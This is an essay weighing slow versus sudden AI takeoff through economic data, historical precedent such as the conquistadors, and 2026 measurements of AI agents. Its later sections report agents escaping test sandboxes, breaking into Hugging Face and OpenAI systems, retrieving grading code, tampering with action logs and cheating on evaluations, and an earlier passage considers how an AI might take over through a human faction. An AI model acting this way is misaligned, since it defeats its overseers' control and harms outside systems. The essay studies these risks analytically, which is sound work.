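Spending on building AI is also different from output that AI produces. A data centre adds to GDP while workers are building it, even if nobody ever uses it. The work AI does there adds to GDP later, when consumers pay for it or other firms use it to produce more. According to the IMF article, GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting huge capital outlays, while understating its wider effects on productivity. Most of what the 2026 figures show about AI is spending on building it. They show that companies expect AI to be valuable, but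 are much weaker evidence of how much work it already does.

Investment of this kind could give an early warning, because companies have to build data centres before they can train and run the strongest models. But it would be hard to interpret, since investors can be wrong about a technology, and spending might fall for financial reasons while capability kept rising.

Revisions to GDP growth can also be almost as large as AI's whole first-year contribution in the worked example, which is about one point. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reported second-quarter growth of 1.5%, and the agency raised it to 2.2% a month later. It raised third-quarter growth by 0.9 points between the first estimate and the second. Part of that increase came from revised price data rather than new purchases. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026)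 explains that software accounted for much of the increase in investment, mainly because the agency had revised the prices it uses to adjust software spending for inflation.

The figures contain no clear sign of the acceleration that Christiano's slow takeoff would eventually bring. They do not refute it either, because three or four years of doubling from a small base can produce similar figures. The events of 2026 show that AI can progress very rapidly, and solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, while the economy grows at an ordinary rate.

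### Models that companies have not released

GDP can reflect only the AI that somebody uses, and the strongest systems are not for sale. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) says that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources say the companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release and have found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

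The report relies on unnamed people, many of them worried, and doesn't measure the size of the gap. But some evidence for the gap is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A year earlier, Byrnes had cited it as a problem that remained unsolved despite large rewards. The proof is a remarkable achievement but has almost no effect on GDP.

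Keeping a model inside a company delays its effect on the economy but doesn't remove many of its dangers. The company can still use it for AI research, and the model can still act badly on the company's computers or escape from them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If both companies become more cautious about releasing models but keep training and using them, the gap between what AI can do and its effect on economic output will widen.

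This also weakens Christiano's argument that profitable precursors will keep the public informed. He assumed that a company with a valuable system would sell it, and until recently companies usually did so within months. A company that considers its best model too dangerous to sell gives up revenue, and investors will accept that only for a limited time. Some insiders therefore favour selling products that use the model in fields like science and mathematics without giving customers direct access to it. The company would still earn revenue, and output might grow, but outsiders would find it harder to judge how capable the model was.

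## What history shows about sudden change and delayed growth

According to Kokotajlo, power has shifted before output in the past, as it would if AI became dangerous while growth stayed ordinary. By 1700, he writes, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the world's oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet world output was still close to its trend since antiquity, and on the estimates he uses, it did not begin to grow really fast until around 1850. He thinks the rest of the world had passed a point of no return by 1700, because people outside Europe could by then do little to prevent European dominance.

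Christiano once described slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 120 years from 1700 to 1820 would shrink to between one and twelve years. So people could lose control of AI some years before GDP moved, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The conquests are therefore a precedent for only one of the scenario's two claims, that loss of control can come before growth.

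### Checking the dates

Kokotajlo's date is about right for Mexico, the Caribbean and Peru, but too early for much of the rest of the world. In 1700 Europeans did not yet control most of the interior of North America, and the Dutch held only parts of the East Indies. The Mughal Empire had recently won a war against the English East India Company, and Britain began to rule large parts of India only after 1757. European states took most of Africa in the late nineteenth century. The position of China and India in 1700 looks hopeless only with hindsight. They still produced almost half of the world's output, by the economist Angus Maddison's estimates.

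Economic historians largely support his account of world output. *The World Economy*, the OECD Development Centre's summary of Maddison's book, reports that average income rose about 50% between 1000 and 1820, or roughly 0.05% a year, and more than eightfold since then, or more than 1% a year. *The Maddison Project* (2024), from the Groningen Growth and Development Centre, describes a later version of his database, which shows pockets of growth before 1820 but no acceleration of the world economy until afterwards.

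The picture for individual countries is different. These are the yearly growth rates of total output that Maddison's estimates imply:

| Period | World | Britain | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Kokotajlo's threshold for noticeable growth today is 9% a year, three times the usual rate. Britain's growth between 1500 and 1700 was already almost three times its medieval rate, but world growth did not triple until after 1700. A critic of Kokotajlo similarly argued that growth was fast by historical standards well before 1700, and that an observer would have recognised the change by about that date. Kokotajlo replied that the point of no return had already passed by then, but conceded that the case was weaker evidence than he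 had thought for a gap between power and growth.

All of these figures are rough. A review of Maddison's *The World Economy* calls some of them "merely educated guesswork". For Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, for example, he assumed that income per head grew by 0.17% a year from 1500 to 1820, so his figures for those countries can't show when growth sped up within that period.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates productivity from wages and population, which are much better documented than output. When plague halved England's population after 1300, labour became scarce and wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Had technology improved much, the same number of workers would have earned more. After 1630, they did begin to earn more. The paper dates the start of productivity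 growth to 1600 and estimates it at 2% per decade until 1800, then 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Other historians put the start of growth earlier. Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in British income from 1270, while Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argue that western Europe began to pull ahead around 1500, after the discovery of the Americas and the sea route to India.

Whether conquest comes before faster economic growth depends on the case. Spain had overthrown the Aztec and Inca governments decades before 1600, and its economy grew only slightly faster than the world's over the next century and a half. Britain conquered most of its empire in India and Africa after its growth had accelerated, partly by using what that growth produced. The Spanish case fits Kokotajlo's argument well, while the British case looks more like Christiano's expectation that economic strength comes before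 military strength.

The conquest of Latin America also shows that a regional catastrophe can have little effect on world output. According to Maddison's figures, the region's output fell by almost half between 1500 and 1600. But the region had produced only about 3% of world output in 1500, and world output rose by a third over the same century.

### Small forces and large empires

Kokotajlo argued in an earlier essay on the conquistadors that a small group with a modest advantage can sometimes quickly defeat a far larger one. Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for a time. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, though in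 several battles his opponents had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo credits the conquistadors' better weapons and ships, combined with their experience of this kind of campaign. They knew how to find allies, when they could safely break a promise, and what a hostage was worth. He concludes that an AI might not need godlike technology to take over, since an advantage of this size in military software, persuasion and strategy could be enough.

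Local allies did most of Cortés's fighting, however. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. This weakens the idea that 500 men conquered an empire, but it hardly makes the precedent less worrying. The allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with them and ruled them too. An AI that worked through a human faction could also break its agreements and take control of that faction.

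Disease is a more serious objection. Smallpox swept through the Aztec capital before the city fell, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, from a history textbook, gives disease as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy. An epidemic had also killed the Inca emperor and helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo answers that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the invaders. But a state that loses most of its people and its leaders may lose nearly all its ability to organise, so its strength could fall by much more than its population. Another textbook extract, Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, lists several causes, including firepower, horses, daring and divisions within the empires.

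Albuquerque's campaign is the best reply to this objection, because he had no epidemic to help him. But he also achieved much less. He wanted ports rather than empires, secured Hormuz only in 1515, and never took Aden. Pizarro succeeded quickly in Peru, but rebellions continued there until 1572. In these cases, seizing a capital took months or a few years, while gaining secure control of a region took decades.

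Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and he is unsure what in it would correspond to a failure of AI alignment. He also suggests that computers and the internet might be the modern equivalent of ships, with AI as the steam engine. In that case, the shift of power came with the internet, and AI belongs to the later period, when growth accelerated. The analogy is also limited because Europeans gained power from ocean-going ships and cannons but growth from later inventions, steam engines and factories. A gap of centuries between the effects of different inventions is not surprising. With AI, the same system might be able to both write software for a bank and break into one, which should make the gap much shorter.

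### Steam, electricity and computers

The history of major technologies gives firmer support to the idea that growth comes late.

| Technology | Early practical form | Clear effect on productivity | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power | Watt's improved engine, patented 1769 | Britain, 1830–1870 | 60 to 100 years |
| Electric power | Public power stations, 1882 | US factories, 1920s | 40 years |
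| Computers | Commercial computers, 1951; microprocessors, 1971 | US, 1995–2004 | 25 to 45 years |

Steam engines had almost no measurable effect on Britain's national productivity for most of the Industrial Revolution. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, half a century before James Watt improved it, but *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates that steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, after engineers had developed high-pressure engines that used much less coal.

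Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) explains why electricity took so long to raise productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Machines had to stand near the shafts, and factories had several floors to keep the shafts short. Early adopters of electricity often just replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. These changes required a new factory, so owners whose old one still worked well had good reason to wait.

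In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. Productivity growth in US manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the decade before. In David's statistical analysis, the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of that acceleration.

He wrote the paper because computers seemed to be repeating the pattern. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth rose after 1995, from about 1.5% a year to between 2.5 and 3%, then fell back after about 2004. Although computers may have been the most important invention of their time, their boost to growth lasted about a decade and stayed far below Kokotajlo's threshold.

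Part of the delay may come from how productivity is measured. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) note in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a new general-purpose technology needs a lot of preparation, such as new procedures, retrained staff and reorganised data. This preparation is an investment, but national accounts mostly do not record it as one. Suppose a firm with 100 employees and annual sales of $10 million assigns ten employees to redesign its work around AI. Sales fall to $9 million with the same total staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten people are producing something valuable. When the redesign is finished, they return to their old jobs and sales rise to $12 million. Measured productivity then rises by a third. This overstates the improvement, because part of the gain is a return on the earlier investment, which the statistics never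 counted as an input.

Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, roughly in a J shape. Official figures understate productivity growth while unrecorded investment is growing quickly, and overstate it once firms are mainly enjoying the results. Adjusting for unrecorded investment related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. If AI follows the same course, official productivity could look weakest just as firms prepare to use AI on a large scale.

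These histories are good evidence that growth will lag behind AI capability, but not of how long the lag will be. The delays in the table get shorter with each technology, and AI can run on computers that firms already own. AI may also do some of the reorganising itself, which dynamos could not do. A delayed effect on growth also doesn't make a technology dangerous in the meantime, as factory electrification shows.

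With nuclear fission, the dangerous use did come first. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, and within seven years the United States had destroyed two cities with it. The first full-scale nuclear power station opened in 1956, and nuclear energy has never noticeably raised world economic growth. A government in a hurry needed only a few bombs, while nuclear power stations had to compete with coal. This is close to Kokotajlo's argument about expensive AI. But the United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years and did not take over the world, so a decisive weapon does not automatically produce the point of no return that his argument requires.

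### How often technology jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which progress jumped ahead of its previous trend. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group gathered around ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and partly by searching for images of abrupt graphs, and then looked for usable data. For each new data point, the researchers calculated how many years the old rate of progress would have needed to produce the same gain, and subtracted the years that had actually passed. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it had made a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

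They called a jump large if it was worth at least a century, and robust if it was a clear break from a well-established trend. In the 38 trends they studied, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports 88 jumps of ten years or more. Only 14 of these were both large and robust. They occurred in 12 of the trends, and ten events caused all of them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of buildings
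- the steamship *Great Eastern*, in the size of ships
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables (two events), in the speed of short messages
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of bridge spans
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War, in the altitude that an object reached
- the first intercontinental missiles
- nuclear weapons
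- a ceramic that is superconducting at unusually high temperatures

Because the researchers went looking for jumps, a random set of technologies would probably contain fewer.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest sudden jumps in technological performance. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, an advance that would have taken about 7,000 years at the old rate. However, AI Impacts found no clear jump in destruction per dollar.

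*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists four features that might explain why the atomic bomb arrived so suddenly: a newly discovered physical phenomenon, a huge increase in spending, a late realisation that such a weapon was possible, and a chain reaction that works only above a critical mass. All four have counterparts in the dispute about AI. Christiano would look at the spending, Byrnes at the late discovery and Yudkowsky at the chain reaction. People still disagree about how much each feature mattered for the bomb. A contributor to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* thinks it is a mistake to credit the physics alone, since producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the work. Another replies that people who argue this way choose whatever measure and period will make the jump disappear.

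Some jumps happened because a smoothly improving technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it couldn't cross the Atlantic, so it had no effect on the record for the fastest crossing. Aircraft kept getting faster, and when one finally had the range to cross without stopping, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI agents could follow the same pattern if their skills improve steadily but are of little use for a takeover until the agents can also work unsupervised for months. More encouragingly, Grace points out that anyone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted that military delivery times would fall sharply once rockets had the range.

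The size of a jump also depends on the trend assumed before it. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve, which fits the data for warships better. Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, in chess and image recognition, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more.

This is difficult to turn into a probability for AI. The average trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, which would suggest a chance of about 1% per decade. But AI makes far more progress in a decade than most technologies made in a century, so it may be fairer to count by progress than by years. The chance is then much higher, since on average 14% of a trend's total progress came from such jumps.

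The definition also excludes changes that would matter greatly for AI. In the worked example of self-improvement with a return of 2, software became a thousand times as efficient in 13 months. At the past rate of a threefold gain each year, the same improvement would have taken a little over six years. The software explosion would put AI about five years ahead of its trend, which AI Impacts would not count as even a moderate jump. The rarity of jumps equal to a century of progress is good evidence against an overnight leap from useless to superhuman, but hardly any evidence against a takeoff lasting a year.

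Another of Grace's findings is more relevant to that kind of takeoff. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new ceramic and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

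### Whether the economy has ever skipped a step

AI Impacts studied whether past growth had always followed the pattern in Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, where each doubling in n years comes after an earlier doubling that took no more than 4n years. Kokotajlo was the study's corresponding author.

They found two exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of agriculture, although it had probably never before doubled in as little as 24,000 years. The Industrial Revolution followed the rule.

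World output has doubled only about fifteen times since 10,000 BC, so two exceptions are not negligible. But both rest on guesses about prehistoric populations, with data points thousands of years apart. The earlier one also depends on an estimate that output would have taken about 45,000 years to double at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC. The exceptions show that a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition would have some precedent. But the world economy has never skipped the slower doubling since 3000 BC, a span that includes every period with reliable data.

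### Growth that depended on people

In all of these cases, people did the inventing. Engineers used steam engines to make parts for better steam engines, and they have long used computers to design computer chips, but no earlier technology did the research that improved it. The closest thing to self-improvement in economic history is a feedback loop in which better technology supports more people, who have more ideas for improving it.

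That loop was very slow. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of incomes in England before the Industrial Revolution raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. Even if incomes had stayed that high, a previously stable population would have taken 120 to 230 years to double. An AI company may need only months to double its number of AI researchers.

History gives good reason to expect growth to arrive late, because firms that adopt AI still have to reorganise their work, as factory owners did with electricity. The past speed of invention is a much weaker guide to how fast AI could improve once people no longer do most of the research.

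## Measurements and incidents involving current AI agents

AI agents already do much of the daily work of AI research at the companies that build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that agents did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

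These figures measure how much of the work agents do, but not whether research has sped up. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers get done.

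Staff surveys are the other common source, but a poor one. Anthropic relied on one in its February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) replied that the results provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how difficult it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimate of the self-improvement loop also came from staff reports.

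### How long a task agents can finish

METR's time horizon measures what agents can do directly, rather than by asking people. METR gives each agent more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually makes six attempts at each. For most tasks, it has also paid skilled people to do the same work and timed them. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The horizon is the human time at which the agent's chance of success is 50%.

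An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks as a group, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so they were more like newly hired freelancers than employees who knew the project.

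Horizons have grown faster than informed people expected. In January 2026, when the longest was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she considered this much too low because a new Claude model had reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

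A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year, so a one-week horizon would grow to about ten weeks in a year. That is very fast but still an ordinary exponential, whereas in a software intelligence explosion the doubling time itself should keep shrinking. Tadepalli's figure for the period since 2023 was 131 days, or 4.3 months. A fall to 3.6 months would be a mild acceleration, and a change in the set of tasks could easily account for it.

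The newest time horizons are the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Cotra's 12-hour figure had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). At the latest doubling time, horizons would take more than 16 months to grow from the lower estimate to the higher one.

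METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias that remains untested is that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and distort the doubling time too.

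Measuring AI ability by time horizon can create an apparent jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. An AI that improved at a constant pace would cross the first range very quickly, which could look like a sudden leap in ability on a chart.

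Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and agents do worse on tasks that don't. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, METR found earlier in 2026 that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests.

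### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. The figures cover tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents, which are closer to real research than a test suite is, though the company is measuring its own product. Running time is also an input that includes time spent on mistakes, so it doesn't measure how much useful research the agents did.

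A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

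OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. If they have learned which jobs agents are good at, success rates would rise even with the same agents. If they now trust agents with harder jobs, the figures understate the improvement.

A simple calculation shows how much such success rates could speed up a researcher's work. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten three-hour tasks, spends 15 minutes checking each result, and redoes the failed ones personally. Without agents, the work takes 30 hours. At a success rate of 23% it takes about 26 hours, and at 46% about 19, so the speed-up rises from 1.2 to 1.6. Now suppose that agents succeed at 79% of one half of the tasks and 25% of the other half. The speed-up is then about 1.8. Even if agents became perfect at the first half, it would rise only to 2.2, because the researcher would still have to do most of the second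 half, which is Baumol's point about the remaining tasks.

OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their agents, and their answers implied a similar figure. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's members, or 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, and the result has the usual weaknesses of a survey.

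People also still make the important decisions. In the September figures, high-level planning was a tiny part of what agents did, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's stock of chips had also grown, so agents cannot explain all of the increase.

The spending figures are relevant to Kokotajlo's idea of a stage in which AI can do everything "but badly and expensively". In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay, up from about $600 in mid-August. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 a year for agents that fail most half-day tasks without human help. Christiano expected people to find profitable uses for such AI anyway, and AI research is one. But Kokotajlo's argument depends on this narrow capability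 coming first.

### Choosing the next experiment

Judgment about what to try next may be the most important skill that agents lack, because experiments use scarce chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment separately from programming. In eight open-ended research tasks, AI models chose each experiment and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always did the programming. The paper compared their results with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, and AI models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

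This result bears on whether a fixed stock of chips would stop a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differed on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. A model that learns as much from one experiment as an expert learns from 2.3 is making up for such a shortage. However, eight tasks are a small sample, and researchers may learn little about the largest training runs from small experiments.

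TasteVal seems to conflict with METR's finding that no AI-designed test was useful. The likely explanation is that the model in TasteVal could see how each experiment turned out and choose the next one accordingly. Designing an evaluation provides no such feedback, and the quality of the design depends on the judgment of experienced people, who do not always agree. Anthropic built a different test, in which the task is to pick the better of two safety research proposals, and estimated that human researchers agree with its official answers only 77% of the time.

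### Whether progress itself has sped up

Research could become easier without producing new models any faster. The best public sign that the pace has changed comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its base models' loss on the company's own code. METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computation and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

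This is strong evidence that something changed in early 2026, but it does not show what changed. OpenAI's researchers may have found better methods, with or without much help from AI, and the company also had more chips. The data come from one company and one kind of text. Nobody knows how much more capable a model becomes when its loss falls by a given amount.

METR also investigated Anthropic, which gave it access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The result surprised several specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt, an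 AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public part of the assessment relies mainly on an index of test scores. Judging by public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Training a larger model can produce such a jump. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on including Anthropic's unreleased models.

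In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computation and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

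The two statements can both be true. In the Jones equation, even steady progress requires ever more research effort. If AI now supplies much of the extra effort, it can be a major reason for DeepMind's gains while the index rises no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu may also have been speaking loosely, or the situation may have changed in the intervening weeks. The October report is stronger evidence about the rate of progress because it describes a measurement.

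The technology writer Ramez Naam titled a September 2026 essay *Where's the intelligence explosion?*, a sceptical question that is fair to ask about public models. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found that progress had accelerated on three of them. The acceleration began around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People invented that method, and developers also began using more computation on each answer. A single straight line fits the whole record on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Faster progress therefore doesn't have to come from AI improving AI, and it may be limited to the skills that companies have trained hardest.

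Two replies seem reasonable. First, an acceleration inside companies would reach public models late, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is happening. Second, it is too early to expect an explosion. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, think productivity gains from AI have not reached the threshold for a self-sustaining loop but are probably approaching it.

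Agents have probably sped up research at one or two leading companies, perhaps by a factor of 1.3 to 2. At a factor of two, a year's progress takes six months, which would leave governments with half the time they expected. But this acceleration has built up over many months, while the capabilities of public models rose along fairly smooth curves.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Instead, agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

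METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test and seemed less intent on stealing the answers. Chan and colleagues add that the agents obtained private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Around the same time, on 19 July, five agents got into OpenAI's research computers by building on what others had done. According to OpenAI, they changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved the company's private grading code.

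OpenAI discovered the intrusion into its research computers and shut down part of its training system on 20 July. It then paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It later called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, citing at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but setup errors had left the models connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository that programmers use.

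In an assessment published in September, Anthropic blamed both the models and the configuration. The models had seen evidence that their environment was real, but they discounted it and pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. These do not include an incident that British government testers reported. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

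The agents in these reports were trying to complete a task or get a good score, and they treated other people's security as an obstacle. None of the reports describes an agent seeking power. This behavior is less alarming than a plan to take over, but a more capable agent that behaved the same way could do much more damage. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests looks like a mild form of the same problem.

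The attempt to alter records is more worrying because it relates to Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would behave well until it could hide everything it did. The OpenAI agents acted while they were still easy to catch, which is evidence against current agents being perfectly patient deceivers. It is only weak evidence about later systems, because an agent that successfully waited until it could hide its actions would not appear in any incident report.

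### Harm while growth was ordinary

The break-ins happened in a year when the US economy was growing at about 3%. The agents worked inside the companies that had built them, so they did not depend on the things that delay growth, such as customers adopting a product, factories being redesigned or regulators granting approval. In Kokotajlo's comparison, the delay between a harmful capability and harm was short, and in at least some cases the harm occurred before the companies had released the models involved.

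This partly supports the claim that danger can come before growth. The incidents show that agents can do harm their developers fail to prevent, but not that agents could resist a serious attempt to stop them. Entering a company's computers falls far short of a point of no return, since people remained in control of the machines and OpenAI could turn its training system off.

These measurements and incidents are poor evidence for the other claim, that AI would go suddenly from useless to overwhelming. The agents involved belong to product lines that millions of people already pay for. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue on this scale is a sign of the useful precursors that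 Christiano expected, whereas Kokotajlo's first route to danger assumes there would be hardly any such precursors.

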